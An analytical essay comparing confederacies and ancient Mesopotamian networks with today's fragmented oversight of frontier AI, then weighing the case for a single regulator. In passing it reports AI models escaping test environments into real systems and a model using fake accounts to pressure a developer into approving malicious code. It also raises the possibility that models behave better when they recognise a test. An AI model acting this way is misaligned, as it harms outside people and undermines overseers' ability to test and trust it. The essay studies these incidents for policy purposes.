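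Voting didn't solve the problem of enforcement. In the Old Swiss Confederation, each of the 13 cantons had one vote, whatever its population. The confederation banned its citizens from joining foreign armies without permission, but Swiss soldiers and foreign rulers usually ignored the ban. French mediators sometimes had to help keep the confederation together. In ancient Greece, the Boiotian League submitted important questions to the councils of its member cities. This protected the cities from the central body, but it did not stop them from fighting each other or stop Thebes from dominating the league.

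Birch wrote in *Institutional Dimensions of Northern Iroquoian Confederacies and Implications for Contact Period Geopolitics* (2024) that confederacies "do not serve to govern so much as to coordinate". Coordination may be all their members wanted. The confederacies in the 2022 comparison lasted about 250 years on average, and the Swiss one about 500, so weak enforcement powers did not make them short-lived. However, Birch chose the cases to illustrate an argument, and alliances that dissolved within a few years are less likely to appear in the historical record.

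Some confederacies survived only by changing their form of government. The clan chiefs of Koguryŏ, in northern Korea, elected a supreme commander from among themselves. The office later became hereditary, and the confederacy became a kingdom. Independence from a central ruler also didn't necessarily give ordinary people a say. At Mayapan, in Mexico, the lords who shared power on a council could each tax and command thousands of people.

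### Connected cities in Mesopotamia

A recent study claims to have found decentralised organisation on a much larger scale. Between about 3900 and 3000 BC, as people in Mesopotamia built some of the world's first cities, Uruk-style pottery, seals and buildings spread into northern Mesopotamia, western Iran and southeastern Anatolia. Some archaeologists attribute this spread to colonies, or to a powerful southern Mesopotamia that extracted raw materials from its neighbours. Others attribute it to trading communities or independent cities.

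In *The network structure of the urban revolution*, Benati and Lozano (2026) asked what kind of network each of five explanations would produce. They compiled a list of 957 reliably dated sites and mapped those with Uruk-style remains in three successive phases. They then linked the sites by rivers and overland routes reconstructed from sources such as historical maps and the terrain.

In the first phase, as many as 85 percent of the links followed the Tigris and Euphrates, and the sites formed long chains. Regional clusters appeared in the second phase, and a few longer links joined them in the third. The clustering coefficient, roughly the chance that two sites linked to a third are also linked to each other, rose from 0.18 to 0.30, then fell to 0.27. The average shortest route between two sites rose from 10.6 links to 11.8, then fell to 10.1. Benati and Lozano concluded that the later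 networks fit decentralised interaction better than strong central control. In *Networks Before States* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026), Benati suggests that regional integration developed before formal states and markets.

The links are routes that people could have taken, but we don't know whether they did. The researchers kept only the routes that joined occupied sites and helped to connect the network, so some of the connectedness comes from the method. Their evidence on central control is mixed. Their measure of how far routes depended on a few key sites fell from 0.48 in the second phase to 0.34 in the third, but in discussing their comparison with simulated networks, they report a rising trend in centralisation across the three phases.

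Benati and Lozano acknowledge that one can't infer the institutions behind a network from its shape. They even compare the later phases to early railways in the northern United States, a region that had governments at every level.

Researchers also disagree about whether integration came before states. *Morphodynamic Foundations of Sumer* describes Uruk-period settlements as clustered and hierarchical, organised around urban institutions. *The emergence of urban scaling in Ancient Southwest Asia* dates the change from locally bounded to regionally integrated settlement systems later, to the Bronze Age. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as integration and as a state.

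Even if Benati is right about the order, a map of possible routes cannot show whether cities governed jointly. Two cities can trade timber for grain for generations while each makes its own laws. They begin to form a polycentric system when they also adjust to each other under shared rules, for instance by agreeing on how to settle disputes between their merchants.

Trade links can also help one group dominate others. The working paper *The Dawn of Civilization* connects the ancient metal trade to the rise of hierarchy. The researchers estimated how much it would have cost traders to bypass each place on their route, according to BSE Focus' *Metal trade, cities, and the rise of inequality*. Where a detour was expensive, a local elite could charge traders heavily to pass. The routes between Mesopotamia's cities may therefore have helped some rulers concentrate power.

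## Who oversees frontier AI now?

The bodies that oversee frontier AI are easier to study than the cities of ancient Mesopotamia, because their laws, agreements and reports are mostly public. This makes it easier to find out whether they take account of each other's rules. The table shows what the main bodies could see, publish and stop in early December 2026.

| Body | What it may see | What it may publish | Can it stop a release? |
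|---|---|---|---|
| US federal testers | Models that companies choose to submit | The government keeps its rules for testing private | No |
| California | Companies' safety plans and incident reports | Yearly summaries of incidents, without names | No, but it can seek fines |
| EU AI Office | Documents and, on request, the model itself | Little that companies count as trade secrets | It can demand a recall within the EU |
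| UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies agree to share | Its own findings | No |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Safety tests of services for the public | A list of approved services | Yes, within China |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Its own reports, with some redactions | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever each agreement covers | Their own reports, with redactions and possible delays | No |

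Most leading developers are American, and in the United States the company that builds a model decides whether to release it.

### The White House Accord

During the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). SpaceX, which owns xAI, now appears in its place. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six companies.

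Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure problems get fixed.

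The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls and "will aim" to have the board committee meet.

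Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The auditors may start work a month before the company has any agreed standards for them to check.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord allows for later laws. For now each company can write its own rules, but the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might eventually give them shared rules.

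### Federal testing

President Biden's 2023 order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office and signed a new AI order in June 2026, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Before the new order, his administration had already begun to expand testing by agreement with companies. In May, the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

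The June order led to a voluntary framework, which officials reviewed with leading companies in August. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) explains that a company can submit an advanced model for government testing up to 30 days before its public release, and that a classified threshold determines which models qualify. If testers find a serious danger, they can warn the company but cannot use the framework to delay the release. The government has other ways to press a company, such as withholding contracts, but they are not part of the testing.

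Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials have not published the framework and that smaller labs are unhappy about this. A developer that has not seen the threshold may not know whether its next model is above it. Foreign regulators and American states also can't easily adapt their own rules to an unpublished framework.

### The states, and the attempt to override them

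California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. Neither law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

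State attorneys general can also use older laws against unfair or dangerous products. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida in June, for allegedly presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). If the states win, a court could order OpenAI to change ChatGPT, but only long after people began using it.

Opponents of these state powers have wanted the federal government to override them, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. CGTN reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, was still complaining of "bureaucratic hurdles" from state legislatures in May 2026. A president can tell federal lawyers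 to sue a state, but only Congress or a court can override the state's law. The accord is not a law, so it doesn't change what the states can do.

### The European Union, Britain and China

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over American developers. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The office can request documents and access to source code, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.

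The EU's AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers that refuse the AI Office's requests. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. However, developers don't need the office's approval before they release a model, so the office will often act when people are already using it.

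Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still obey the Act, which is binding even though the code is voluntary.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, has no legal power to demand a model or stop its release, but it has published findings that were awkward for a developer. In 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model ran without its usual safeguards and that the institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people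 and organisations. In one incident it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The institute published its report on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. The episode exposed a weakness in the overseer's testing as well as in the model, because the test itself had harmed outsiders. In October Anthropic published its own investigation alongside a second report from the institute. Anthropic and the institute disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. Training may have improved the models, or they may have been better at recognising a test.

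China is the main exception to the rule that developers release AI systems before regulators examine them. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment and register services that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China can keep unregistered services off the market and suspend services that break the rules.

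China's regulator has the clearest power to block a release, but it mostly uses that power against different dangers from the ones most Western tests cover. Its assessments concentrate on prohibited content, including political content, and the rules don't cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China. A Chinese standards committee published a framework in 2025 that also covers loss of control over AI, but it is voluntary.

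### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

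Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models, according to a Ukrainian report on the agreement (Syzov, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal what was redacted. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

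OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The company has agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR, each with its own scope. These assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay may matter as much as a redaction, because a warning about a model is less useful once a newer model has replaced it. METR works inside both companies, so the seven arrangements involve six organisations.

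Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The team has similar access but lacks an examiner's authority, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can give the bank orders. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

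Gyges is right that METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's work, including when Anthropic could have blocked publication, which partly answers the charge that it is too close to the company. But we can't predict from this record what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model.

### What METR could establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an assessor can do with such access. METR (2026) first examined Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey about how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed partly because of evidence from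 outside the report, including its own tests.

In its next report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for another danger, misalignment in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither, and they didn't change any conclusions after the company read it.

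Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

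An assessor working this way can establish whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion, but can't rule out a danger that nobody yet knows how to test for. The assessor's agreement may also not hold for long. If models are safe mainly because they lack certain abilities, each more capable model weakens the argument that they are safe.

Two further publications followed on 5 November, after METR had gained much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published this view 16 weeks after the date it concerned. A review that takes this long comes too late to inform the decision to release the models it covers, though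 it can still improve the next report.

The second was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could speed up other AI developers. The concern is sensible, since a safety report that helped competitors build stronger models faster would partly defeat its purpose.

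METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement of the missing evidence. The October review, which relied on a single document, had no redactions. Greater access gave METR better evidence, but also more evidence that it couldn't publish.

### More than a hundred international institutions

The international bodies are more numerous but less powerful. In 2025 Geith and colleagues analysed more than a hundred institutions that deal with AI governance. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), summarising that analysis in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, report that the institutions have no hierarchy, are concentrated in Europe and differ only weakly in function. The similarity in function counts against calling the field polycentric, because Blomquist and Schröder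 would expect the centres to do different things.

International AI initiatives also have uneven membership. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) notes that a UN advisory body looked at the seven most important initiatives in 2024 and found that only the G7 countries belonged to all of them, while a hundred other countries belonged to none. Chesterman, who worked on the UN report, describes the international response to AI as fragmented and "overwhelmingly non-binding".

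Chinese Premier Li Qiang announced the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Guey and colleagues compared its proposed design with 14 other institutions and agreements, giving each up to five points for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The EU's AI Act scored five. WAICO scored one because, as of June 2026, it had a name, a host city (Shanghai) and a statement of purpose, but almost none of the structures it would need to act.

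They also scored what each one emphasises, adding points for national sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting them for rights and safety. WAICO scored +2 and the AI Act −2. WAICO would admit any sovereign state, whereas many Western-led bodies choose members who share their values. Of the other cases, only China's 2023 declaration combined open membership with such a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development.

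Guey and colleagues compare stated intentions, and they take WAICO's from a founding announcement but some of the others' from finished laws. They did not try to cover the whole field. If WAICO develops as they expect, it will mainly help poorer countries get access to AI. It might later set safety standards, but nothing in its design so far would let it test a frontier model or investigate an incident.

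Guey and colleagues include a network of national AI safety institutes, which is closer to such work. Its members can compare methods, but the network can't make a developer submit a model. Proposals for an international agency with real authority go much further than anything governments have agreed to.

### Polycentric or fragmented?

Since no single body has final authority over frontier AI worldwide, the question is whether the many bodies take account of each other.

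Some of the best evidence that AI regulators take each other into account comes from the American states. New York's governor presented the RAISE Act as building on California's law, and California's emergency office can accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, if there is one. The federal government and the states disagree about who should regulate AI, but they can turn to the courts, which are the kind of central mechanism included in the 1961 definition.

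Assessors have also prompted others to act. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its models' tests and found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. While collecting records for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious. On 30 September METR's president told a Senate subcommittee about such incidents across the industry (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

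But many of these connections run through the companies. METR, the British institute and the federal testers each depend on a developer for access, under separate agreements. The developer knows what it has shown each of them, but they may not know what it has shown the others. American and British government testers examined some models jointly in 2024, so they can work together directly. Still, a developer that can end an assessor's access has a power over the assessor that no farmer in Valencia has over the water court.

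Coordination is weakest across borders. A developer may have to report an incident within 15 days under California's rules, within 72 hours under New York's from January, and within two to 15 days under the EU's code, depending on the harm. No court can settle a conflict over AI between any two of the EU, the US and China. If the AI Office ordered a model recalled, Americans could keep using it. Chesterman also warns that companies may move to countries with more permissive rules.

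Heikkila and colleagues recommend treating polycentricity as a matter of degree. By that standard, oversight within the United States is partly polycentric, though its federal layer is mostly voluntary. The assessors and the British institute have begun to influence what companies and legislators do, but they have few formal ties to each other. Global oversight is still closer to fragmentation. If METR found a dangerous fault in a model, it could warn the developer, but no shared rule would require anyone to pass the warning on to authorities in London, Brussels or Beijing.

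## What is the case for a single regulator?

A single regulator could turn one assessor's warning into an order that every developer under it had to obey. In the founding analysis of a global regulator, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of treaties to assess how far countries should place AI under one international institution. Supporters of a single regulator, national or international, more often start from the dangers of AI.

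### The least careful developer

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Roytburg 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its models. If a future model could do far more damage, everyone's safety would depend on the least careful developer and on whoever oversees that developer.

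Suppose five developers each have their own overseer, and each overseer has a 2 percent chance per year of letting through a catastrophic model. If the overseers make mistakes independently, the chance that at least one lets such a model through is 9.6 percent per year. Now suppose one equally reliable regulator oversees all five developers and uses the same tests for each. If dangerous models get through because the tests are faulty, the regulator fails with every developer or with none, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent. Common-cause failure, normally an argument against relying on one body, helps here because the goal is to prevent even one catastrophe.

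This result depends on giving each developer only one overseer. If all five overseers examined every developer, a dangerous model would have to get past all of them. The result also depends on a regulator for the whole industry being as reliable as a smaller one. If the single regulator had a 10 percent chance of error instead of 2 percent, it would do slightly worse than the five smaller ones.

The five overseers could also get much of the benefit of a merger by agreeing to use the same good tests. But an overseer under pressure from a local company may stop applying them, and somebody then has to overrule it. Whoever can do that, even a court, has part of a single regulator's authority.

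Developers can also weaken oversight by threatening to leave. A government that expects to lose a company's jobs and taxes has a reason to relax its rules before any company moves. A national regulator would prevent companies from using this threat to get looser rules from American states, and an international one would do the same for countries.

Moving is harder than this argument suggests, because a frontier developer needs enormous data centres, scarce researchers and rich customers. Regulators of a large market can set terms for every company that sells there. The head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wants every country to exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). But exclusion only blocks sales, so a company could still train a model in a permissive country and use it there for its own research.

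### Experts, emergencies and blame

Few people can examine a frontier model competently, and AI companies want to hire them too. Cihon and colleagues point out that separate organisations must each pay for their own machine-learning experts. If a country divided 60 suitable people evenly among 12 overseers, each overseer would have five, too few to cover hacking, biological weapons and many other dangers. Developers also have a reason to prefer one examiner, because each additional person with access to a model could leak or steal it.

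Ostrom's police research supports this kind of pooling, because crime laboratories served many departments. But the laboratories didn't command those departments, and a shared testing centre for AI wouldn't need the final say over releases either. It would need a legal right to examine models, which METR and the British institute lack, but a legislature could grant that right without creating a single regulator.

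Speed is a better reason for central authority. If a model began attacking computer systems, somebody might have to order its developer to shut it down, tell cloud companies to cut it off and warn hospitals and banks, all within hours. Five authorities that had to agree first could lose most of that time. If each could order a shutdown alone, they would act faster but make more mistaken orders. If each had a 3 percent chance of making a mistaken order in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 14 percent.

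An emergency power can be narrow and temporary, like a dictator's in the early Roman Republic, so the body that holds it need not also write the standards and set the fines. The developer can also usually switch off its own model faster than any official can order it to. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall all the copies.

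A single regulator would also find it harder to shift blame. Cihon and colleagues give an example from environmental treaties, which answer to no central authority when they overlap. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These spare the ozone but are potent greenhouse gases, so one treaty was promoting what another was meant to reduce. Countries took nearly three decades to agree on an amendment that resolved the conflict.

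With one regulator, legislators would know whom to question. However, a regulator that had approved a dangerous model would have a motive to hide the evidence, and other agencies might never have seen it. Ostrom makes this point about police bribery. Auditors, courts and parliamentary committees can investigate a regulator without regulating AI themselves, but only if they can see the information it had, and METR's experience shows how much of that information companies want to keep secret.

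### What the history of treaties suggests

Cihon and colleagues weighed six considerations, each with cases from other fields.

| Consideration | Does it favour centralising? | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | Yes | Fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization (WTO) kept trade measures out of environmental treaties |
| Efficiency and participation | Yes | Hundreds of environmental agreements burden governments with meetings and reports |
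| Slowness and brittleness | No | Tariff talks took eight months in 1947 and 91 months from 1986 |
| Breadth against depth | No | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping | It depends | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to bodies that suited them |
| Policy coordination | It depends | Separate trade agreements merged into the WTO, but only after decades |

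The WTO case shows that a powerful central body can influence fields beyond its own. That influence isn't always an advantage, since the environmental treaties might have worked better with the trade measures their negotiators were afraid to include.

"Forum shopping" here mostly means governments choosing between international bodies, which is different from a company choosing its regulator. It can do good. When talks on landmines stalled in one forum, campaigners and some governments left and negotiated a ban, the Ottawa Treaty.

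The tariff talks suggest that large agreements are slow. In 1947, 19 countries agreed to cut tariffs by 26 percent. The talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and achieved a 38 percent cut, at about an eighth of the earlier pace per month. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the later talks also covered services and intellectual property and set up the WTO. But Cihon and colleagues expected AI talks to be slow too, because a few states have most of the technology and companies know more about it than governments do. A national regulator would avoid slow international talks, since it needs the consent of only one legislature.

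Industry may also find it easier to capture, or gain control of, a central body, because lobbyists have only one target. Critics accused the World Health Organization, for example, of giving in to corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. However, having many regulators may also help companies, since a rich company can send lawyers to 20 agencies and a small charity can't.

Centralising also makes a regulator's mistakes more harmful. If the only regulator tests no models below a certain size and a developer builds a dangerous small one, no authority will examine it. With several regulators, one might have set a lower limit and warned the rest. Cihon and colleagues suggest expiry dates for rules, regular renegotiation and a structure that can grow one part at a time. These would help a single regulator correct a known error, but it might take longer to notice one without another regulator's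 results to compare with its own.

They concluded that the case for a central institution depends on its design. A powerful, adaptable institution with a manageable set of tasks could be an improvement, but a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation" because it would block better efforts. They recommended monitoring the existing bodies for a while to see whether their rules conflict, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps on their own initiative.

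The historical cases illustrate the considerations but can't show how much weight each deserves. Most of them also concern agreements between governments about things governments control, such as tariffs.

### What has changed since 2020

Later writers pay more attention to the companies. Chesterman reviewed a 2025 book by Matthijs Maas, one of the three researchers behind the 2020 analysis, and criticised it for saying too little about the shift of power from governments to a few firms. At a UN summit in 2024, governments made commitments on digital technology but only "call[ed] on" companies to respect human rights. They did not want to create an ambitious new institution and lacked the money for one. Maas's book treats AI governance as a set of overlapping bodies that policymakers can improve, and it doesn't propose a single institution either.

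Governments have also discovered that they can influence AI development through the chip supply, which the 2020 analysis mentioned only briefly. Frontier models require huge numbers of advanced chips that very few companies can make. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide. By comparison, each of the goods that countries control to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has between six and 59 manufacturers.

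American export controls show that a government can restrict access to AI technology and later loosen those restrictions. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls from chips to the weights of some advanced models. Chesterman reports that the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, though it kept and adapted controls on chips. An international system that relied on one country's export rules would be vulnerable to political changes in that country.

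### Licences for frontier models

The simplest form of single regulator is a national agency that issues licences. LawAI, a legal research institute, described what this might involve in the United States in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written while President Biden's AI order was in force. The government would track and license specialised AI hardware and the creation and release of frontier models. LawAI concluded that existing laws could support parts of this, but the full scheme would almost certainly need a new law.

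Belfield suggests building up to licensing in steps. At first, a company would have to notify the government before training a frontier model. Later it would have to submit a structured argument that the training was acceptably safe, much as the operator of a nuclear power plant does. Eventually it might need permission to begin. The regulator would make a second decision before release, when it could demand more tests or safeguards. A company that refused to cooperate would not be allowed to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

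Aguirre's September 2026 statement likewise calls for licences before development and before release. It also calls for criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself.

The power to permit training is the more far-reaching one, because it covers models that companies intend to use only internally. It is also harder to use well, since nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Belfield therefore uses the amount of computation used in training as a proxy for danger, with extra scrutiny above 10^26 arithmetic operations, and expects this threshold to rise so that it covers only the largest models.

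The computing threshold for regulation would have to fall over time to keep covering the same level of danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability drops to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. If a regulator kept its threshold at the frontier, it would stop checking abilities it had once considered dangerous. If it lowered the threshold, it would soon have to supervise far more than a few companies.

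### An atomic energy agency for AI

Many proposals for an international AI regulator are modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverted it to weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors verify the declarations with visits, cameras, seals and samples. They measure the material carefully because the agency estimates that about eight kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb.

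Nuclear reactors are licensed by national regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the United States, not by the IAEA. The agency publishes safety standards, but a country can generally decide whether to write them into its own law. Its inspectors also depend on national authorities to keep the accounts of nuclear material that they check. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily, and not of their weapons.

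The IAEA also cannot punish a country by itself. If its board finds that a country has broken its obligations, it can report the matter to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. These are the same five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb three years later. The IAEA is therefore one layer in a system that includes national regulators, a separate treaty and the Security Council, rather than a single regulator of nuclear energy.

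Belfield's "International AI Agency" would work similarly. National regulators would oversee the developers, while the agency set common safeguards, checked that each country applied them and helped its members share the benefits of AI. A second agreement would penalize countries without a certified regulator by barring them from importing the most advanced chips. This would be a strong incentive for countries that have to import those chips, but a weaker one for China, which has its own chipmakers, and for the United States, whose companies design the leading chips.

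Chips, like plutonium, are scarce, physical and countable. But a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy, so an inspector could account for every chip and still miss a stolen model. Belfield also says the scheme would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for giant data centres.

In September 2026 the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Its 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI reached certain levels of ability. They did not ask for it to have the power to license models or order them off the market, so it would be closer to the real IAEA than to a world regulator.

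### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would go much further. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe, which they think could take decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, another competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

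Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The limit is strict. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. Anyone with more chips than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a monitored site. The treaty would also prohibit some research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limit on computation useless. If a country defied the treaty, members could use diplomacy and sanctions, and then other means to disrupt the work.

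An executive council would govern all this, beginning with two members, the United States and China. Two governments can change a rule faster than 190 can, but if both have to agree, either can block the change. The treaty also supports each country verifying separately, because neither trusts the other. So even this highly centralised plan has more than one overseer for verification.

Miotti (2026) made a similar demand for a ban in September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone can accept very large sacrifices to prevent it. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the treaty. People who think the danger is much smaller, or that the treaty would be easy to evade, have less reason to accept such sacrifices.

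### The power to refuse

One of those costs is giving governments more control over a technology they could misuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could exploit centralised data centres and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence.

That answer works only for people who share the forecast. For less extraordinary models, the alternative to a single licensing agency is several weaker regulators rather than rule by a handful of executives, and none of those regulators could shut a company down alone.

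Recent events in the United States illustrate this worry. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration stalled the release of its Mythos model, according to Roytburg. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the government had "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and singled out Anthropic's chief executive by name. The administration did this without a licensing law. Under such a law, an official could refuse a licence to a company the president disliked and cite safety as the reason.

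Published criteria and a right of appeal would make such abuse harder but would not prevent it entirely, because a developer could win its appeal after six months in court and still lose its lead over its rivals.

### States that will not join

An international regulator faces a more immediate problem, because the two governments it most needs don't want one. Neither the United States nor China signed the September call. Speaking at the UN the day after the call was published, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (Xinhua 2026) reports that he said the Justice Department would watch the technology closely, and that the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, had just proposed a multilateral framework for managing the risks.

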